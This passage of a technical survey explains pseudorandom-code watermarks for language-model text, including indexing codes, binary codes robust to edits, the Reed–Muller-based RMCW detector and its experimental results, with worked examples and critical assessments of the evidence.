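Common words show why the majority code is so sensitive to this. In a block of 1,001 random bits, the majority leads by about 25 on average. At the frequency Qu and colleagues found in web text, the block contains about 34 copies of "the", which all carry the same bit if each token has one bit. If the model had no real alternative at those places, these copies add 34 bits to one side, enough to overturn a typical majority. Longer blocks make this worse, because the number of repeats grows in proportion to m, while the margin grows only with √m. A random mask over the text's bits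 would cancel the bias, but after a deletion the detector could no longer line the mask up with the text.

### Symbols that name positions

Golowich and Moitra remove both conditions with what they call an indexing code. It also starts from a binary pseudorandom code that corrects substitutions, but the text encodes the positions of the 1s in the binary codeword. Each symbol represents a position, and the decoder puts a 1 in every position that appears at least once and a 0 everywhere else, so the order of the symbols doesn't matter.

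For a binary codeword of n bits, the encoder sends about n ln 2 ≈ 0.69n symbols. In a random sequence of that length, each position is left unnamed with probability about e^(−ln 2) = 1/2, so the number of named positions is close to the number of ones in a random codeword.

With n = 8, the binary codeword 10110010 has ones at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. The encoder draws six random positions, for example 3, 8, 3, 1, 7 and 1. Position 8 should be absent and position 4 is missing, so the encoder replaces the 8 with a 4 and sends 3, 4, 3, 1, 7, 1. When the number of distinct positions drawn differs from the number of ones in the codeword, a few positions remain wrong, and the binary code has to correct them. The encoder leaves these errors in place so that a random binary codeword always produces a uniformly random sequence of symbols.

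An editor now moves the last two symbols to the front, deletes the 4 and inserts a 6.

| Step | Symbols in the text | Named positions | Decoder's binary string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3 4 3 1 7 1 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 10110010 |
| Reordering | 7 1 3 4 3 1 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 10110010 |
| Deletion of the 4 | 7 1 3 3 1 | 1, 3, 7 | 10100010 |
| Insertion of a 6 | 7 1 3 6 3 1 | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 10100110 |

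Only positions 4 and 6 of the binary string end up wrong, whereas a decoder that compared the symbols place by place would find mismatches in four of the six places. An insertion or deletion changes at most one bit of the binary string, and a substitution changes at most two. Reordering symbols within a codeword changes none, although the theorem counts each moved symbol as a deletion and an insertion.

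In the full construction, ρ different symbols stand for each position, and a secret random table records which symbols stand for which position. An editor without the table can't predict which position a new symbol stands for, and half the time that position already has a 1. If an editor replaces a share r of the symbols at random, about 1 − 2^(−r) of the binary string's bits will be wrong. That is 7% for r = 10%, 29% for r = 50% and 46% for r = 90%. Since the binary code can correct any fixed share of errors below one half, the indexing code can correct any fixed share of edits below 100%, including worst-case edits by an editor without the key.

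To use the code as a watermark, the program randomly assigns each vocabulary token to one of the code's q symbols. At each step, it outputs a token from the class the codeword specifies if that class is probable enough. Otherwise, it samples in a way that preserves the model's average probabilities but often produces a wrong symbol. The decoder treats these embedding errors as substitutions, so they no longer have to be independent.

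The main theorem gives a sound and undetectable watermark that withstands worst-case insertions, deletions and substitutions in a constant fraction of the tokens. The vocabulary size must be polynomial in the security parameter, and the entropy rate, meaning the text's entropy as a fraction of the maximum for that vocabulary size, must be constant. The theorem also assumes a conjecture about functions that depend on only a few hidden input bits. Golowich and Moitra consider this conjecture weaker than the assumptions behind the parity-check code.

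The conditions depend on a parameter α:

- The entropy rate must exceed 6α, plus an allowance for the length of the codewords.
- The vocabulary must have at least (8q/α)^(2/α) tokens.
- The editor may change a share of tokens proportional to α².

The square arises because a long text contains many codewords, and all its entropy may lie in a share α of them. An editor who concentrates on those codewords raises their edit rate from p to p/α. Embedding may leave only about α/8 of their symbols intact, so p/α must be smaller than a constant multiple of α, which means p must be smaller than a constant multiple of α².

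This watermark is zero-bit, but Huang and colleagues have since shown how to add a payload. Their public-key codes over a polynomial-size alphabet have rate 1 − ε and correct nearly a fraction ε of insertions and deletions, which matches the Singleton bound.

### Why prose can't supply the alphabet

The number of symbols must be at least the length of the hidden binary codeword. Suppose there are 1,000 symbols and the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. At each step, the codeword specifies one of 1,000 token classes, each equally often, and at most two of these classes contain a token the model would print. The program can therefore embed the right symbol at no more than one step in 500 on average, or less than once in a text of 200 tokens.

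The theorem's own constants are far more demanding. Since the entropy rate of typical text can't exceed 100%, α must be below 1/6. With 1,000 code symbols, the vocabulary must then have at least 10⁵⁶ tokens, compared with about 50,000 in a typical language model.

Grouping consecutive tokens into mega-tokens, as Golowich and Moitra suggest, greatly enlarges the alphabet but doesn't raise the entropy as a fraction of its maximum, because both grow in proportion to the group size. Twelve tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 form about 10⁵⁶ combinations, but one bit of entropy per token is 6.4% of the maximum for any group size. That limits α to about 0.011, for which the theorem requires groups of more than 230 tokens and tolerates edits to fewer than one group in 200,000.

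A practical design could ignore these constants and use groups of ten tokens. At one bit of entropy per token, a group has about 1,000 likely continuations. If they are equally likely and the table assigns them at random to 1,000 classes, the program can embed the right symbol about 63% of the time. It can't list every continuation, so it would have to generate on the order of 1,000 candidates to find one in the right class. Even with one symbol per position, a codeword would take 693 groups, or nearly 7,000 tokens.

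Grouping also makes order matter again and brings back the synchronization problem. To avoid looking for group boundaries, the detector could read every overlapping ten-token window, which would include all surviving groups. But that gives nearly 7,000 symbols for 1,000 positions, so the symbols would cover 99.9% of the positions whether or not the text is watermarked.

If each group ended at the end of a sentence, the detector could realign after an edit. When an editor changes 5% of the tokens at random, a 20-token sentence stays intact 36% of the time. The indexing code could tolerate that in principle, but the codeword would take about 700 sentences, and a paraphrase that changed a word in almost every sentence would leave the detector almost no intact sentences.

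Golowich and Moitra also propose encoding each large symbol with a second code over a smaller alphabet. This inner code would have to look random and survive edits, and they leave finding one to future work. In later work with Christ and colleagues, they called the entropy requirement unrealistic and constructed a binary code for worst-case edits.

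## Binary pseudorandom codes against worst-case edits

Golowich and Moitra's indexing code needs more entropy per symbol than ordinary prose can supply. Such prose has enough entropy for binary symbols, but a single bit can't identify a position. In December 2025, Christ and colleagues published a code that represents each position with a run of consecutive bits. It was the first binary pseudorandom code proven to withstand worst-case edits to a constant fraction of its bits.

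### Positions and values in binary

The encoder starts from a Reed–Solomon codeword, the values of a random polynomial at n points. It draws positions at random and writes each one in binary, followed by the value at that position. For example, the polynomial 3 + 2x has the values 3, 5, 0 and 2 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, modulo 7. With two bits for the position and three for the value, the 5 at position 1 becomes 01101. If the encoder draws the positions in the order 1, 3, 0, 2, it sends the following bits, without the spaces:

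01101 11010 00011 10000

An editor deletes the third bit, so the string now begins 0101 11010 00011. The detector reads every window of five consecutive bits, so it still finds the last three pairs intact. The first window is 01011, and the detector lists every five-bit string that is at most one deletion and one insertion away from it. These 15 strings include 01101, so the value 5 becomes a candidate for position 1, along with false candidates from the other strings.

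With pairs this short, nearly half of all possible strings are candidates. Longer pairs work much better. Suppose there are about a million positions and a million values, so that a pair takes 40 bits. With the settings that Christ and colleagues use, the codeword has 262,144 pairs, or 10.5 million bits. Their theorem allows one edit per 400 bits, or about 26,000 edits, which can damage at most one pair in ten. The detector could find the rest by reading the windows exactly as they stand, without searching through nearby strings. That search matters for the proof because pairs get longer as the codeword grows, so at a fixed edit rate an editor could eventually hit every pair.

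As in the indexing code, the order of the pairs doesn't matter, so moving a long passage damages only the pairs at its edges. But if each token carries one bit, a 40-bit pair takes up 40 tokens, so swapping two twelve-token clauses would break up the pairs.

### List recovery

The detector now has a list of candidate values for each position, and most of the candidates are false. List recovery means finding every codeword whose values appear on the lists in enough positions. A code with n positions is list-recoverable for list length L and agreement A if, for any such lists, only a limited number of codewords have a listed value in at least A of the n positions. Ordinary decoding is the special case with one value per list.

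In the small example, suppose the lists for positions 0 to 3 are {3, 6}, {1, 5}, {0, 4} and {2}. Only the line 3 + 2x passes through all four lists. If agreement with three lists were enough, the line 6 − x would also qualify, because its values are 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the first three are in their lists.

For Reed–Solomon codes built from polynomials of degree at most k, an algorithm that Guruswami and Sudan published in 1998 finds all such codewords efficiently if

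A ≥ √(k·L·n).

In the example with a million positions, the settings give k = 16 and cap the lists at 256 values, so A is 65,536. Nearly 200,000 positions would still have the right value on their lists after the worst 26,000 edits. The detector reports a watermark if list recovery returns any codeword, so it doesn't need the specific polynomial the encoder used.

### The permuted codes conjecture

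The encoder scrambles the codewords with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could run the same algorithm and recognize them. The key shuffles the positions and, for each position, the possible values. The encoder then replaces about one value in 32 with a random one. If it draws the same position twice, it writes a random value the second time, because repeating the same position and value would reveal the code.

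The permuted codes conjecture states that no efficient program can distinguish such scrambled codewords from random strings, even given many of them. Christ and colleagues conjecture this for every linear code with a large dual distance and for any constant noise rate. A dual distance of d means that any d − 1 symbols of a random codeword are independent and uniformly random, so an attacker who looks at only a few positions learns nothing. Reed–Solomon codes have this property because a polynomial of degree k can take any values at k + 1 points.

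The conjecture is new, but it follows from an older one called permuted puzzles. Cryptographers proposed the relevant version in 2021 for private database searches, in which the database's owner can't see what a user looks up. Christ and colleagues also prove that for alphabets of fixed size, scrambled codewords are so close to random that they can't be told apart from random strings even with unlimited computing power, provided the number of codewords is proportional to log n. The proof doesn't cover the Reed–Solomon codes in their construction, whose alphabet grows with n.

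They also examined what happens without each part of the scrambling:

| Missing step | Why the scrambling fails |
|---|---|
| Noise | Two papers from 2021 broke this version for Reed–Solomon codes |
| Shuffling the values | A few Reed–Solomon codewords satisfy algebraic relations that random strings don't |
| Shuffling the positions | With a binary code, adding two codewords cancels the secret flips, and an ordinary decoder recognizes the sum |

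These attacks are a reason for caution, since simple algebra breaks a slightly weaker scrambling. But the new code avoids a known weakness of its predecessors, whose hidden patterns an attacker can find in roughly n^(log n) steps by trying every small set of positions. A scrambled Reed–Solomon codeword has no such small pattern, and Christ and colleagues consider it plausible that every attack takes a number of steps exponential in some power of n. Some specific conjecture is probably unavoidable, because two other papers from 2025 proved that general-purpose tools such as public-key encryption can't yield a pseudorandom code when used as black boxes.

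### An editor who knows the key

The proof of robustness doesn't depend on the conjecture or on secrecy. If an editor changes one bit in 400, at most one pair in 16 can have more than 4% of its bits changed, which is 16 times the average. The other pairs stay close enough to their original form for the detector to list them. This is true wherever the editor places the edits, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows the key and the codeword and has unlimited computing power. With hidden parity checks, by contrast, an editor who has the key can tell which bits matter most.

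A provider could therefore publish the key without making the watermark easier to remove. But the encoder uses the same key as the detector, so anyone could then also watermark text that the model never wrote. Christ and colleagues point to other schemes that prevent such forgeries, and say they don't know how to give their own code a public encoding key. That key would have to include the shuffles, and Huang and colleagues note that the conjecture would have no apparent use if the shuffles were revealed.

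### Why the watermark needs a stronger code

A watermark must tolerate far more than one wrong bit in 400, because low entropy causes many more errors before anyone edits the text. Christ and Gunn's upper bound on the fraction of wrong bits is 45% even when the model supplies 0.9 bits of entropy per binary token, and it approaches one half as the entropy falls.

If the detector accepted strings further from each window, its lists would become too large. About a third of all 40-bit strings differ from a given window in at most 45% of their bits, so each window would put about a third of all possible values on every position's list. After a few dozen windows, the lists would contain nearly every possible value.

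The position is part of the cause, since it takes up half of each pair and carries no information about the polynomial. Christ and colleagues can't leave it out, because the detector needs it to place each value after an insertion or deletion. Instead, they write s consecutive values of the polynomial after each position. This turns the Reed–Solomon code into a folded Reed–Solomon code, which treats those s values as a single large symbol. Folded codes also allow list recovery with much longer lists.

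With 300 values of 20 bits after each position, a window has 6,020 bits. Only about four strings in 10¹⁵ differ from it in at most 45% of their bits. Such a codeword has about six billion windows, which together would put only about 0.003% of the possible symbols on each list. In principle, the lists can therefore distinguish the true symbols from the others. But the 300 values form 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible symbols, and no computer could write down 0.003% of them.

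The proof requires even larger groups. If the share of wrong bits is 1/2 − p, it uses s = 8/p², which is 3,200 for p = 0.05. Detection takes polynomial time only if s stays fixed as the codeword grows, because the exponent is proportional to s. Christ and colleagues describe faster detection as an open question.

The folded code also requires a variant of the permuted codes conjecture, because it isn't linear over its larger alphabet.

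### How entropy limits the edits

The resulting watermark tolerates worst-case edits to a fraction of the text on the order of α⁷, up to logarithmic factors, where α measures the entropy per binary token. The exponent comes from three steps:

- With entropy proportional to α, the share of wrong bits may be as high as 1/2 − α², so the code has a margin of only α².
- The number of further edits that the folded code tolerates is proportional to the cube of this margin, or α⁶.
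- As with the indexing code, an editor can concentrate on the codewords that hold the entropy, which costs another factor of α.

Ignoring constant factors, α⁷ is about 0.008 when α = 0.5, or one edit in 128 bits. When α = 0.1, it is one edit in ten million bits.

These figures are too generous, because the formal theorem requires an entropy of 8α per binary token, plus an allowance for incomplete codewords at the ends of the text. Binary tokens have at most one bit of entropy on average, so α must be below 1/8. A text with 0.5 bits per token has α = 1/16, for which α⁷ is one in 268 million. With the proof's constants included, even a text with maximum entropy may have only about one edit in 20 billion bits.

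The theorem shows that, in principle, an undetectable watermark can survive some constant rate of worst-case edits at any constant entropy rate, which no earlier scheme had achieved. However, it gives no protection to a text of realistic length. The theorem covers an editor who knows the key, but its proof assumes that the prompt doesn't depend on the key, so it excludes a user who already has the key when requesting the text.

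The watermark as described is zero-bit. Christ and colleagues say a version with a positive rate follows immediately, but don't work it out.

### Turning edits into substitutions

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues showed how to convert any binary zero-bit code that tolerates enough wrong bits into one that tolerates edits, without assuming a new conjecture. If the original code lets anyone encode with a public key, so does the new one.

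Their tool is an embedding of edit distance into Hamming distance, which Chakraborty, Goldenberg and Koucký introduced in 2016. It maps two strings that are a few edits apart to strings that differ in only a few positions. A pointer starts at the first bit of the input string. At each step, the program copies the bit under the pointer to the output, then either advances the pointer or leaves it in place, according to a random table with a separate entry for each step and bit value. Both strings use the same table, so their pointers can separate only when they read different bits.

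Deleting the second bit of the codeword 1010101010 gives 110101010. Comparing the two strings position by position gives eight mismatches. In the embedding, both pointers read a 1 at the first step and, in this example, the table moves both forward. At the second step, the codeword's pointer reads a 0 and the other reads a 1, so the outputs differ. If the table's entries for this step are "move" for a 0 and "wait" for a 1, both pointers are then on the codeword's original third bit. The outputs agree from then on, so there is only one mismatch in total.

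The table has this combination of entries a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the gap between the pointers changes at random whenever they read different bits, until it closes. A random walk typically takes about t² steps to cover a distance of t, so t edits can produce about t² mismatches. The bound holds only with constant probability, because the walk sometimes takes longer to close the gap.

To build the code, Huang and colleagues run the embedding backwards. The encoder takes a codeword of 1.5n bits, for example from Christ and Gunn's parity-check code, and tries to reconstruct an n-bit string that the embedding would turn into it. Usually no string fits exactly, because a waiting pointer copies the same bit again where the codeword may have a different one. The encoder flips the conflicting bits, about a quarter of the codeword. The parity-check code tolerates any error rate below one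 half, so edits can corrupt almost another quarter. Each bit of the new string copies a different bit of the codeword, so if the codeword looks random, the string does too, even to someone who has the table.

### What the squared loss costs

Because t edits produce about t² wrong bits, a block of n bits can tolerate only on the order of √n edits. Huang and colleagues therefore join many independent blocks, each with its own key and table. The decoder tries every stretch of the received string with every key and succeeds if any one block decodes.

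For example, a million bits could form 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits. At about 32 edits per block, the whole string would tolerate on the order of 32,000 edits, or 3%. Shorter blocks tolerate a larger share of edits, but each block has to be long enough to look random, so the tolerated share must shrink as the codeword grows. The theorem covers n^(1−c) edits in a codeword of n bits, for any positive constant c.

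The constants chosen in the proof lower the limit in the example from 32,000 edits to about 400. That is less than one edit per block, so more than half of the blocks would be intact even without the embedding. Huang and colleagues state that the squared loss is inherent to this embedding and leave a better conversion as an open problem.

The guarantee also assumes an oblivious editor, whose changes don't depend on the key or the codeword. Someone who decides in advance to delete every hundredth bit meets this condition, but someone who reads the string before choosing edits doesn't. The assumption is needed because the bound on mismatches holds for a table chosen independently of the two strings. Everyone can see the tables in the public-key version, but the theorem doesn't cover an editor who uses them to choose edits.

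### Adding a payload

Huang and colleagues use the zero-bit code only for a short random seed, so that they can carry a message at a high rate. The seed generates a mask that makes an ordinary codeword look random, as in Christ and Gunn's design. Edits cause two new problems for this construction.

The blocks carrying the seed make up a small part of the text, so a burst of edits could destroy them all. Christ and Gunn scatter their bits across the whole codeword, but the decoder could no longer collect them after an insertion or deletion. Huang and colleagues keep each block whole and insert it at a random place in the masked codeword. They also protect the seed with an ordinary error-correcting code, so the decoder can recover it even if some blocks are lost. Once the decoder has the seed, it treats the blocks as insertions, whose share of the codeword approaches zero as the codeword grows.

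The other problem is synchronization in the masked codeword. With a larger alphabet of fixed size, the seed can generate a fresh synchronization string for each text, which the decoder can rebuild after recovering the seed. This avoids the visible pattern of a fixed index, and rates can then come arbitrarily close to 1.

A binary symbol is too small to hold such an index. Many older binary codes separate blocks with long runs of zeros, which anyone could see. Huang and colleagues instead use a different random linear code for each block, again generated from the seed, so that the blocks differ without markers. This brings the rate close to 1/2, the limit for linear codes that correct even one deletion.

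The table compares the guarantees from both papers. Here n is the length of the codeword or text, and c and ε can be any small positive constants.

| Construction | Alphabet | Rate | Edits tolerated | Editor's knowledge | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues, code | Binary | Zero-bit | n/400 | Key and codeword | Permuted codes, for Reed–Solomon codes |
| Christ and colleagues, watermark | Binary | Zero-bit | About α⁷·n | Key and text, if the prompt doesn't depend on the key | Permuted codes, for folded Reed–Solomon codes |
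| Huang and colleagues, basic code | Binary | Zero-bit | n^(1−c) | None | Learning parity with noise* |
| Huang and colleagues, with payload | Binary | 1/2 − ε | n^(1−c) | None | Learning parity with noise* |
| Huang and colleagues, with payload | Fixed size, larger for smaller ε | 1 − ε | n^(1−c) | None | Learning parity with noise* |
| Huang and colleagues, with payload | Grows with the security parameter | 1 − ε | Almost ε·n insertions and deletions | None | Golowich and Moitra's conjecture |

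\* Either in a strong form or together with a second conjecture about hidden parity checks.

The two approaches can also be combined. The method for adding a payload accepts any suitable zero-bit code, including secret-key codes that tolerate a constant fraction of edits. Applying it to the code by Christ and colleagues should give a binary code with a rate near 1/2 that tolerates a small constant fraction of edits. The editor would again have to be oblivious, and encoding would require the secret key.

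### One bit of entropy per token

All the binary guarantees so far are for edits to bits, but people edit words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 16 bits per token, so replacing one word can change up to 16 bits. One bit of entropy per token also becomes only 1/16 of a bit per binary symbol, so α in the theorem by Christ and colleagues is at most 1/128, and α⁷ is at most about one in 560 trillion.

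Mazor and colleagues showed in April 2026 how to avoid this loss. They randomly split the vocabulary into two classes so that each token gives exactly one codeword bit, and the entropy the watermark needs no longer depends on vocabulary size. It is enough for a constant fraction δ of the tokens to have at least one bit of entropy each.

The detector has to match each token with the split used to embed it. Drawing a new split for every token would make the embedding errors independent, but a single deletion would then pair all later tokens with the wrong splits. Mazor and colleagues use one split for a whole codeword and draw a new one for the next, so an unlucky split can ruin one codeword without ruining those that follow.

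Combined with the code by Christ and colleagues, this watermark tolerates worst-case insertions, deletions and substitutions in a fraction of the tokens on the order of δ⁴, again up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is smaller because the share of correct bits now exceeds one half by an amount proportional to δ instead of α². Ignoring constant factors, δ⁴ is 6% for δ = 0.5 and 0.01% for δ = 0.1. With the constants from the underlying code, the watermark tolerates at most about one edit per million tokens, even if every token has a full bit of entropy.

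For random substitutions, the guarantee is much stronger and assumes only that learning parity with noise is hard. Mazor and colleagues prove that the watermark survives if an editor replaces any fixed share of tokens below one half. The editor must pick the tokens to replace at random, and each replacement may depend on the original token, as with a fixed table of synonyms, but not on its context.

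Most tokens match their codeword bits only by chance, and so do their replacements, so replacing these tokens does not lower the expected share of correct symbols. If every token has one bit of entropy, the program can choose the class in at least a quarter of cases. Suppose it chooses in a quarter of cases, an editor replaces 40% of the tokens, and every replacement of a chosen token is wrong. The chosen tokens then contribute 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% correct symbols and the others contribute 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. The total is 52.5%, which is still above chance. At a replacement rate of 50%, the total falls to exactly one half.

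Mazor and colleagues consider a model that writes "Zero" or "One" with equal probability at every step. No watermark in this model's output can survive worst-case changes to half the words, because an editor who changes at most that many can turn any output into any one of at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that still flagged all of these would also flag a random sequence of the two words at least half the time.

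Random deletions are harder, because tolerating many of them requires a binary pseudorandom code that can withstand them along with worst-case substitutions in almost half the positions. Mazor and colleagues know of no such code, so they have to assume that errors are independent, which they call unrealistic.

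## Looking for surviving fragments: the Reed–Muller watermark and its tests

The pseudorandom codes come with proofs, but at the edit rates of ordinary rewriting they need far longer texts than people usually want to check. The detector in RMCW, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for short fragments that still fit a pattern from a Reed–Muller code, one rarely found in unmarked text. It doesn't recover the embedded codeword or work out which tokens are missing.

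### Straight lines through a grid

A Reed–Solomon codeword lists the values of a polynomial in one variable. Reed–Muller codes extend this to several variables. In *Reed-Muller Codes*, Abbe, Sberlo and colleagues count them among the oldest and simplest families of codes. Sudan and Tauman (2002) define each codeword as the list of values that a polynomial of total degree at most d takes at every point over a finite field. The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so uv has total degree 2. With two variables and a field of q elements, the codeword fills a q × q grid.

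For example, the polynomial f(u, v) = 1 + uv + v² gives this grid modulo 5:

| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| u = 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| u = 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| u = 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| u = 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The row u = 1 contains the values of 1 + v + v², and the column v = 3 contains the values of 3u. The diagonal from the top left reads 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, which are the values of 1 + 2t² for t from 0 to 4. A line may also leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. Starting at a 2 in the top row and moving one row down and two columns right each time gives 2, 3, 1, 1, 3, the values of 2 + t².

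In general, the points on a line have the form (a₁ + t·b₁, a₂ + t·b₂). Substituting them into f gives a polynomial in t of degree at most d, because u and v are both linear in t. The values of f along any line therefore form a Reed–Solomon codeword, as Stanford's *Locality and Locally Correctable Codes* explains.

Theorists have long used this property to check a large table of values by reading only a small part of it. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) credits Rubinfeld and Sudan with the first such test. Their test reads selected grid points, but in watermark detection the grid point an edited token came from is unknown. The detector needs only the spacing between the symbols, because if a fragment starts three columns later than expected, its symbols are values of f(u, v + 3), which is another polynomial of the same degree.

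### Writing the grid and testing windows

RMCW divides the vocabulary into 17 keyed bins. A secret seed determines the ten coefficients of a two-variable polynomial of degree at most 3, whose values fill a 17 × 17 grid. The program reads the grid row by row, which gives 289 target symbols, and then starts again from the top. At each step, it adds δ = 5 to the logits of the tokens in the target bin.

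That bin's share rises to 90% if it started with one seventeenth of the probability, to 60% if it started with 1%, and to only 13% if it started with 0.1%. Choosing freely among 17 bins would take 4.1 bits of entropy per token. Ordinary prose has less, so the program has to distort the model's choices and still makes many embedding errors.

The detector needs the binning key but neither the seed nor the language model. It converts the text into bin numbers and picks windows of 12 equally spaced symbols. The spacing, called the stride, is 1 for neighbouring tokens and can be up to 45 in a text of 500 tokens. A window passes if some polynomial of degree at most 3 agrees with at least 10 of its 12 symbols.

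The Berlekamp–Welch algorithm finds such a polynomial g without trying every combination of wrong places. It uses a second polynomial, E, that is zero at the wrong places. If yⱼ is the symbol at place j, then E(j)·yⱼ = E(j)·g(j) everywhere, because either the symbol is right or E(j) is zero. If Q is the product E·g, this gives 12 linear equations, Q(j) = yⱼ·E(j), with only eight unknown coefficients. The program solves them, divides Q by E to get g, and counts how many symbols agree with it. If the row 1 3 2 3 1 in the small grid arrived as 1 3 0 3 1, E would be x − 2, because the symbol in column 2 is wrong.

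The test would be useless if random windows often passed. There are 17⁴ polynomials of degree at most 3, and each has 1 + 12·16 + 66·16² = 17,089 strings within two changes of its codeword. These sets don't overlap, because any two codewords differ in at least nine places. Out of 17¹² possible strings, the share that passes is

17⁴ × 17,089 / 17¹² = 17,089 / 17⁸ ≈ 0.00000245,

or about one in 408,000. A text of 500 tokens has 489 windows of neighbouring tokens and 11,115 windows over all strides. Random symbols would therefore produce a passing window of neighbouring tokens in about 0.12% of texts, and a passing window at some stride in up to 2.7%.

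Real text isn't random, however. A constant is a polynomial of degree 0, so a window with the same token in 10 of its 12 places passes the test under any key. A list whose items start with the same word at regular intervals could therefore trigger a false alarm.

Windows in marked text can also fail because of the grid's layout. A window of twelve neighbouring tokens fits in one row from only 6 of the 17 starting columns. From four others, one or two symbols fall into an adjacent row, which the test can tolerate if there are no other errors. Windows that start in the remaining seven columns are split too evenly between two rows to lie on one line.

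### A theorem about substitutions

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for substitutions in a single window that lies on a line. If each symbol is wrong independently with probability ρ, the window passes with probability at least

(1 − ρ)¹² + 12ρ(1 − ρ)¹¹ + 66ρ²(1 − ρ)¹⁰.

This is 89% for ρ = 10%, 56% for ρ = 20% and 1.9% for ρ = 50%. Even 1.9% is useful because a 500-token text has about 170 windows of neighbouring tokens that lie entirely within one row. About three of these should pass at ρ = 50%, compared with 0.0004 expected by chance.

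Under the theorem's definition, marked and random windows are distinguishable if 99% of this probability exceeds the chance that a random window passes. That condition holds up to an error rate of about 81%, but at 80% only 4.5 marked windows in a million pass, compared with 2.4 random ones. A text of ordinary length has too few windows to show this difference.

For deletions, Wang and colleagues offer an argument and experiments, but no theorem. They argue that a deletion leaves the fragments on either side intact. Suppose an editor deletes each token of a 500-token text with probability 20%, leaving about 400. Any twelve consecutive tokens in the edited text were also consecutive in the original with probability 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%. The 400 tokens contain 389 such windows, so about 33 should be intact, before allowing for row ends and embedding errors. At a deletion rate of 50%, the expected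 number falls to 0.1.

### Four watermarks after editing

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued news texts from C4 for up to 500 tokens. Wang and colleagues compared RMCW with three other watermarks and used human-written continuations as unmarked text. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Edit | RMCW | Green list | Exponential sampling | "Pseudorandom code" |
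|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Random deletion of 20% of words | 90.0% | 98.2% | 79.1% | 55.2% |
| Deletion of about half the sentences or paragraphs | 98.1% | 96.4% | 93.8% | 45.9% |
| Truncation to one continuous half | 98.9% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 39.7% |
| Synonyms for up to half the words | 86.6% | 69.5% | 21.1% | 29.9% |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 8.3% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
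| An emoji after every word | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The green list does better than RMCW after random deletion because an edit spoils only the green-list readings next to it, whereas RMCW needs a run of at least ten mostly correct symbols. The exponential-sampling baseline does worse than both. It hashes the four preceding tokens, so each reading needs five consecutive tokens intact.

RMCW's detection rate fell as the rate of random word deletion rose, from 98.8% at 10% deletion to 64.9% at 40% and 39.1% at 50%. The last figure is higher than the estimate of 0.1 intact windows suggests. The tolerance for two mismatches helps, and so does the editing program's deletion of whole words, which keeps the tokens of each surviving word together. Removing entire sentences barely affects detection, since the remaining sentences contain long unbroken runs of tokens.

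RMCW has a large advantage after synonym substitution, but it used a tilt of δ = 5 and the green list used δ = 2, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the code. The substitutions were also crude, because the program took replacements from the dictionary database WordNet without regard to context. In one news report, it replaced "at" with "atomic number 85" because At is the chemical symbol for astatine.

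No watermark in the table survives paraphrasing well, because few runs of the original tokens remain. *VOW* (2026) reports detection rates below 10% for another token-level watermark after paraphrasing by two language models.

### Two doubtful comparisons

RMCW detects an average of 82.5% of texts over the seven rows, and the green list detects 67.6%. Most of that gap comes from the emoji test. Without it, the averages are 80.3% and 78.9%.

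Surviving pieces of the codeword can hardly explain the emoji result. If an emoji follows every word, any 12 neighbouring tokens should include about five or more emoji tokens, and the test allows only two mismatches. Yet a version of the detector restricted to neighbouring tokens still flagged 86.1% of these texts. The emoji may be triggering the test themselves, perhaps because tokenizers split many of them into pieces that recur. Wang and colleagues used the same unedited human texts as negatives throughout, so their false-positive rate wouldn't reflect this effect. Running the detector on human text with added emoji would show whether it occurs.

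Readers can learn little about Christ and Gunn's construction from the column for the pseudorandom code. Wang and colleagues reused software from a repository that appears to belong to Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024), who note in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* that Christ and Gunn gave no implementation for language models. The baseline encodes a keyed bit sequence with a small linear code, and its description doesn't mention the random majority blocks that protect Christ and Gunn's code against deletions.

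Its scores after truncation also look odd. It detected 39.7% of the marked texts. If the rest had scored like human writing, a random marked text would have outscored a random human one about 70% of the time. The measured figure was 40.7%, so most of the missed texts must have scored below nearly all human writing. This suggests a problem in the implementation or its scoring, in addition to any lost synchronization.

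### Which parts of the detector matter

Tolerating two mismatches matters far more than searching over strides. When Wang and colleagues required all 12 symbols to fit, detection fell to 94.1% on unedited text, 29.7% after random deletion and 25.8% after synonym substitution. Restricting the detector to neighbouring tokens lowered detection after synonym substitution only from 86.6% to 84.3%. It raised detection after random deletion from 90.0% to 92.6%. A window with a stride of 17 runs down a column of the grid but spans 188 tokens, and a single deletion in the middle moves half of its symbols into the wrong column.

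Detection also depends on the text's length and the model that generated it. RMCW detected 55.5% of unedited texts at 100 tokens, 87.6% at 200 and 96.0% at 300. With OPT-1.3B, it detected only 87.1% of unedited C4 texts, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

Computer code leaves a model fewer choices than prose. On a set of short Python tasks, Llama solved 46.7% without a watermark and 34.5% with RMCW, and the detector found the mark in 37.2% of the programs. The green list lowered the share of tasks solved about as much, to 35.7%, but its detector found the mark in only 12.8% of the programs.

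### Calibrating the score

To combine the windows into one score, the detector first tries 500 windows at various strides and keeps up to eight strides that look promising. For each of these, it draws more windows at random, counts how many pass, and calculates the probability that at least that many would pass in unmarked text. It then multiplies the smallest of these probabilities by the number of strides it kept.

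Wang and colleagues call the result an approximate score, not an exact p-value, and it can overstate the evidence. The correction covers only the strides the detector kept, not all those it considered. The calculation also treats the windows as independent, although they overlap and the detector can draw the same one repeatedly. At a stride of 45, a 500-token text has only five windows, so a window that passed by chance would turn up in about a fifth of the draws, and its repeated passes would look like overwhelming evidence.

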